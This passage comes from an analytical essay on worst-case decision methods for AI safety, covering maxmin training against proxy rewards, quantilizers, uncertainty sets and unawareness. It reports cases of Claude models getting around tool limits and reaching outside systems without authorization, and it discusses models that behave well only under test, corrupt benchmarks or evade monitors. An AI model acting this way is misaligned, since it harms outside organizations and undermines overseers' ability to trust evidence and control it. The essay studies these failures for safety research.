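
The algorithm first collects runs of the reference policy, then repeats four steps:

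1. Run the current policy.
2. Train a neural network to tell its actions from the reference policy's, and use the network's output to estimate *L*.
3. Calculate *p*, *χ*² and the worst-case reward.
4. Adjust the policy to raise the worst-case reward.

Liu and colleagues compared this with *occupancy-regularized policy optimization* (ORPO), a method by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan that maximizes the proxy minus a penalty based on *χ*². They used five environments:

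- **Traffic.** Self-driving cars merge onto a highway. The proxy counts their speed instead of everyone's travel time.
- **Pandemic.** The agent sets lockdown rules. The proxy leaves out political costs.
- **Glucose.** The agent gives insulin to a simulated patient. The proxy measures the cost of treatment, not the risk to health.
- **Tomato.** The agent waters plants. The proxy adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
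- **RLHF.** A language model answers prompts. A small reward model supplies the proxy and a model over 100 times larger supplies the true reward.

In the following table, the reference policy scores 0. The worst cases leave out situations and actions that never occurred under the reference policy.

| Environment | *r* | True reward, ORPO | True reward, maxmin | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, maxmin |
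|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| RLHF | 0.4 | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Maxmin training improved the worst case in every environment, often by a very large margin. In Traffic, Tomato and RLHF, it lost roughly 25 to 35 percent of ORPO's gain in true reward. It also took longer. Training time in Glucose rose from about 7 hours to 37, mostly because of the work of estimating *L* accurately.

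None of the worst cases is above 0, though. The reference policy scores exactly 0 under every reward in the set, so a designer who cared only about the worst case would keep it and not train. The trained policies are therefore not the maxmin solutions. They fail less badly than ORPO's policies, but they are not guaranteed to improve on the reference policy.

A smaller uncertainty set did produce such a guarantee. One version of the algorithm was trained on the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of the proxy's features, with unknown weights. Under that assumption, its worst-case reward was 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic. But the true rewards in these environments use features that the proxy omits. When Liu and colleagues allowed for those features, the worst-case rewards fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

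Better estimates of *L* account for part of the improvement. When Liu and colleagues gave ORPO the same estimates, its worst case in Tomato was −1.1, better than maxmin's −1.4. This ORPO policy entered unfamiliar situations about three times as often as the maxmin policy, but only about 0.003 percent of the time. The maxmin policy would have the better overall worst case only if the reward in those situations were below about −13,500.

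### What each bound takes on trust

| Limit on the optimizer | What nature can choose | What the designer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Any hidden cost with a limited average under the base distribution | The base distribution rarely causes harm, and discarded actions have no large hidden benefits |
| Relative-entropy penalty | Any independent error with a thin enough tail | The tail of the error, and its independence from true value |
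| Maxmin over correlated rewards | Any reward with a given correlation to the proxy | The correlation, and a reference policy that covers everything the new policy does |

Of these three sets, the quantilizer's gives the most useful bound on harm because the designer needs to know nothing about the proxy's errors. The designer does need evidence about the base distribution. If that distribution consists of human actions, someone would have to check about three million of them and find no harm to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a million causes harm.

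A limit on relative entropy gives a useful bound when losses have a known maximum or a thin tail. Ordinary samples provide little evidence about the tail, because the errors that matter may be too rare to appear in them.

The correlation, *r*, is hard to establish for a similar reason. In Traffic, Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and the trained policy had a higher true reward than the reference policy only when *r* was 0.3 or 0.4. They suggest estimating *r* from a sample of actions for which people know the true reward.

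Such a sample can miss the error that matters most. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for one action that the reference policy takes once in a million times. The action's true reward is average, but the proxy overstates it by 100. The correlation is about 0.995, and with that value the formula correctly gives a worst case of about 0, meaning that always taking this action may be no better than following the reference policy. But a designer who checks 100,000 actions has a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. They would then estimate a correlation of exactly 1, which removes the penalty, so the algorithm would maximize the proxy.

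## When the uncertainty set leaves out what the system can do

The designer who checked 100,000 actions and missed the overrated one used a correct formula, but the true reward was not in the uncertainty set. Any worst-case guarantee can fail this way. Suppose a company is deciding whether to let an AI agent handle its purchasing, which would be worth 60 if all goes well. A team lists what might go wrong, and finds that the agent could overpay suppliers, which would cost 20, or order goods nobody needs, which would cost 50. The worst result on the list is a gain of 10, so maxmin favors using the agent. But the agent has an email account and uses it to agree to a ten-year contract that costs 400. The company loses 340, even though the team's arithmetic was correct.

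The case that the older theories are inadequate for capable AI systems consists of four claims:

1. A capable system finds options that its designers never listed.
2. What a system can do depends on its ability, so the uncertainty set depends on the design it is supposed to help people judge.
3. The system can influence the evidence that people use to draw the set.
4. A set wide enough to allow for all this gives a vacuous bound, and maxmin then forbids every action.

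### Options nobody listed

An uncertainty set can cover actions without listing them. Carroll's linear contracts protect a principal against actions that nobody has named. The company could do something similar by having its bank refuse purchases once losses could exceed 50, and by making every contract invalid without a director's signature. The agent could then waste at most 50, whatever it tried. The team would still have to list the kinds of loss the agent can cause, and neither limit would prevent a leak of customer data. But there are far fewer kinds of loss than possible actions, so the team is more likely to complete that list.

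Real systems already do things their developers did not plan for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in their own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that in most cases a model met a restriction and kept going. A developer who assumed that a model would either finish its task within the rules or stop would have left this behavior out of the uncertainty set.

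These cases are good evidence that developers work with incomplete lists, but they do little to support the stronger claim critics need, that nobody could write a complete one. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and gives few details, to protect the organizations involved. Outsiders therefore can't judge how hard each action would have been to foresee, but an experienced security tester would probably have thought of most of these categories.

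Anthropic responded partly by extending the list. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company tested its detection and blocking tools on the reported cases, and they blocked all of them. This check is necessary, but it covers only actions the company already knew about. The same article reports that some training environments had rewarded models for working around restrictions in their tools, which means that training there had been selecting for actions outside the developers' list.

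### A set that depends on the design

In Wald's example, the buyer's choice of inspection plan does not affect the proportion of defective units in a batch, but an AI developer's choice of design affects what the system will be able to do. The developer can still use worst-case reasoning by finding the worst case for each design, over the set of things a system with that design could do, and then comparing the results. Appel and Kosoy's hypotheses have this form, since each one assigns a separate set of distributions to every action.

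However, if a more capable system can do everything a less capable one can, and more, its worst case is at least as bad. By this comparison, a developer who follows maxmin never has a reason to prefer the more capable system.

| System | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | 10 | −5 |
| Strong | 100 | −500 |

Under maxmin, a developer would build neither system. Under Hurwicz's rule, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst results, the developer would build the strong system if the weight on the worst result were below about 0.15, the weak system if it were between 0.15 and 0.67, and neither if it were higher. The argument for building the strong system therefore has to come from outside the uncertainty set. It might be evidence that the system is aligned, an incentive for it to behave well, or a limit on harm that does not loosen as the system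 becomes more capable.

The developer also has to know each design's worst case before building it. The limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include that the company's models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Informed people can disagree even about what existing models can do. The evaluation group METR had extensive access to private data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research and development.

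### Evidence that the system can influence

Statisticians narrow an uncertainty set by collecting data, and they normally assume that the thing they are studying has no stake in their conclusions. An AI system can affect the data even without such a stake. Maier and colleagues point out that a recommendation system changes its users' tastes, and so changes the data people use to judge it. They expect this effect to grow as systems gain influence, but leave it out of their main argument because the research is still preliminary.

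A misaligned system might also deliberately influence the evidence. It could behave well whenever it recognizes a test, or tamper with the measurements. *My research methodology* gives the example of an agent that designs a computing cluster and corrupts the benchmarks people use to estimate how well the cluster performs.

The older theories can handle this problem when people can put an upper limit on how much of the evidence the system could have changed. The economist Charles Manski bounded the results of surveys with missing answers by considering every way of filling in the gaps. Suppose overseers have 1,000 records of a system's work, and two of them show harm. If the system could have disguised harm in at most 50 other records, the true rate of harm is between 0.2 and 5.2 percent. If it could have altered every record, the upper limit is 100 percent and the records are useless for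 ruling out harm. Overseers therefore benefit from records the system cannot alter. Fudenberg and Liang's designer similarly checks the AI's report against a success rate learned from another source.

Evidence is harder to judge when nobody knows how likely it would have been to reveal a problem. In October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's argument that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They thought the risk probably was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's report also made them think the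 company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high, and a developer then publishes a reassuring report. If such a report would appear 90 percent of the time when the risk is low and 5 percent of the time when it is high, the reader should lower their estimate to about 1.4 percent. If it would instead appear 60 percent of the time when the risk is high, the estimate should fall only to about 14 percent.

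Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their doubt about how sensitive the methods are is not evidence that any model hid anything. But if the risk is low mainly because the models can't do much, the same evidence will be less reassuring about more capable models.

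### When a wide set forbids an action

People can't be sure what a capable system can do, so they might widen the uncertainty set until it includes everything. Critics say that maxmin then forbids every action, but that depends on which options the feared disaster threatens. Suppose the company in the purchasing example also considers a loss of a million.

| What the set contains | Worst case with the agent | Worst case without it | Maxmin choice |
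|---|---|---|---|
| The listed problems | 10 | 0 | Use the agent |
| A loss of a million, only with the agent | −999,940 | 0 | Do without it |
| The same loss with or without the agent | −999,940 | −1,000,000 | Use the agent |
| Any action, but with losses limited to 50 | 10 | 0 | Use the agent |

As with contamination sets, maxmin rules out the agent because of a feared disaster only if that disaster could not also happen without the agent. If anything could happen with or without the agent, maxmin ranks the two options equally.

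This does not remove the difficulty for AI developers. A developer deciding whether to release a new kind of system may well face the second row of the table. Another developer, who expects a careless rival to release something similar anyway, would choose the third row. The two could agree about the rule and every payoff and still reach opposite decisions. Minimax regret would not help in the second row, where the largest regret is 999,940 with the agent and 60 without it.

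The fourth row avoids the problem. It includes more actions than the first row, even ones nobody has thought of, but a limit on losses keeps the bound useful. The range from 0 to 1 played the same role when Wald allowed every distribution on it.

### Preparing for every model to be wrong

Hansen and three other economists, Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, developed a theory for decision-makers who have several models and suspect that none of them is correct. Let *Q* be the set of models. An imaginary opponent can use any of these for free. It can also use a distribution outside *Q*, but it then pays a penalty that grows with the distance to the nearest model. If relative entropy measures the distance, an act with utility *u* is worth

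*V* = the minimum, over all *P*, of [the expected value of *u* under *P* + *θ* × the relative entropy of *P* from the nearest model in *Q*].

This formula includes two earlier rules as special cases. If *Q* contains only one model, the result is Hansen and Sargent's rule. If *θ* is extremely large, the opponent stays inside *Q*, and the result is maxmin expected utility over the models.

For example, suppose one model gives a 1 percent chance of losing 100 and another gives a 3 percent chance.

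| *θ* | Worst-case probability of the loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 3% | −3.0 |
| 50 | 19% | −8.8 |
| 20 | 82% | −33.8 |

An ordinary maxmin decision-maker would consider no probability higher than 3 percent. The new rule allows for a true probability higher than either model predicts, without giving every imaginable distribution the same influence.

The theory therefore covers cases where the truth may lie outside the set, as long as the truth is a probability distribution over known states. With relative entropy as the distance, an event with zero probability under every model in *Q* keeps zero probability. Another measure of distance could avoid this, but the event would still have to be among the states. In the purchasing example, no distribution over the team's two listed problems can give any probability to a ten-year contract.

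A related remedy from research on learning is to include an extra term in the regret bound, as some bounds do, that depends on the distance between the real environment and the best model available. If the model's errors add 0.01 to the regret each round, the bound rises by 100 after 10,000 rounds. Appel and Kosoy object that this remedy usually requires a model that is nearly right in every state, while realistic approximations often fail outside certain regions. The objection is more serious when the search is strong, because a strong search may select exactly the states where the model fails. Appel and Kosoy's own approach avoids the extra term but still needs a true hypothesis.

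### Discovering new possibilities

Economists use the term *unawareness* for never having thought of a possibility, which is different from judging it impossible. In 2013 Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø published a theory of how beliefs should change when someone becomes aware of something new.

A state of the world can specify which outcome each act would lead to. Suppose a developer can release a system or wait, and thinks that each choice can end in success or failure. There are 2 × 2 = 4 states. If the developer then realizes that sabotage is a third possible outcome, there are 3 × 3 = 9. If the developer instead thinks of a third act, such as releasing the system to a few users, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One discovery can therefore add many states, because a new outcome may follow from any act.

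Karni and Vierø give axioms under which the discovery does not change the relative probabilities of the states the person already knew about. They call this *reverse Bayesianism*. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a ruled-out state among the remaining states in proportion to their probabilities, and reverse Bayesianism takes the probability of a newly discovered state from the old states in the same way. If two old states had probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, and the new ones receive 20 percent in total, the old states end up with 72 and 8 percent.

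The theory doesn't determine the 20 percent figure, which a developer would most like to know. Keeping the old ratios can also be unreasonable. A developer who learns that a system can evade one monitor should probably become less confident in the other monitors too. And the theory applies only after the discovery, which may come too late if the first sign of a new possibility is a disaster.

In a later theory, published in 2017, Karni and Vierø consider people who expect to discover outcomes that they can't yet describe. These people's choices reflect how likely they think a discovery is and how good they expect it to be. Suppose a system is worth 10 if nothing unknown happens, and the developer puts a 1 percent probability on an unknown outcome. The developer should use the system if they expect the unknown outcome to be better than −990. This makes the doubt explicit without assuming the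 worst. But the developer has to supply both the probability and the expected value of the unknown outcome, and the representation theorem, like Gilboa and Schmeidler's, doesn't require either to fit the evidence.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a log of 1,000 failures contains 20 kinds that occurred only once, the next failure has about a 2 percent chance of being a new kind. The method assumes that the next failure comes from the same source as the others. A more capable model, or one that is looking for something new, would break that assumption. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the new failure would be.

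### Limiting what a system can affect

The spending limit in the purchasing example holds no matter how capable the agent is, and engineers can test it without relying on the agent's behavior as evidence. Of the older answers, this is the strongest response to the four claims. But it requires the limit to be in place, and developers have believed that a limit was in place when it wasn't.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. The testers' uncertainty set left out real organizations' systems because the testers were mistaken about the test environment, not because they failed to imagine what a capable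 model might do.

Anthropic then had trouble finding all the incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and a fourth incident turned up in August while the company was assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, which found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is fairly strong evidence about those transcripts, because the scan recovered every known incident. But four recovered cases can't show how often the scan would miss an unfamiliar kind of incident. Because Claude was reviewing Claude's behavior, a misaligned model could also have influenced the evidence, although nothing in the assessment suggests that this happened.

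A real barrier seems to have worked better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, in tests run inside the company's isolation software, reviewers found no case of a model breaking through to reach outside resources. They did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. Developers who rely on limits therefore still need an uncertainty set, but it can cover whether the barrier is configured correctly, which engineers can check in advance, instead of everything a model might attempt.

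Strict limits also have drawbacks. After the October findings, Anthropic cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. The Tribune reports that the company also stopped some public evaluations or moved them offline. This prevents one way for models to cause harm, but it also removes evidence about how they behave online, which developers will want before they let customers use the same models online. Limits also work poorly for harms that nobody can measure, such as persuasion.

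### Whether safety methods escape the problem

Christiano's method of telling failure stories also misses any category of failure that nobody has thought of. Within a category, though, one general story can cover cases that nobody could describe. The story about plans that gain influence in ways people cannot see applies to every such plan. If a training method prevents all of them, the researcher doesn't need to list them.

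In *My research methodology*, Christiano expects that experiments could reveal failures that theory did not anticipate, and he wants theoretical and practical work to go on at the same time. He thinks there is perhaps a 50 percent chance that no major theoretical insights are coming and that only empirical work matters. He tests ideas on simple imagined models first because he doubts that a method that fails on them would work on complicated ones. That is a good reason to reject a method early, but a method that passes could still fail on a more complicated system.

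One of the eight main claims about misalignment in Anthropic's Risk Report is that the company's threat modeling, meaning its account of how harm could come about, is sufficient. The report covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that this list is not exhaustive.

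The report also relies on probabilities where a strict worst-case argument could not. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that is both undetected and present in all situations. If they did, the company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends more on such a model not existing than on the safeguards containing it. This is a reasonable way to argue about risk, but it needs evidence that such models are rare, and such a model would be the most able to distort that evidence.

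Quantilizers come closer to avoiding the problem, because their bound does not require a list of harms. A base distribution of human actions does not grow with the system's ability, and overseers can collect evidence about it before the system exists. However, a quantilizer gives up any action that people would never take. This is a minor loss for many purposes, but it would defeat the point of an AI like the company founder that Byrnes describes. To benefit from such a system, developers have to let it choose options they could not have listed, so they need some other way to limit the harm those options can do.
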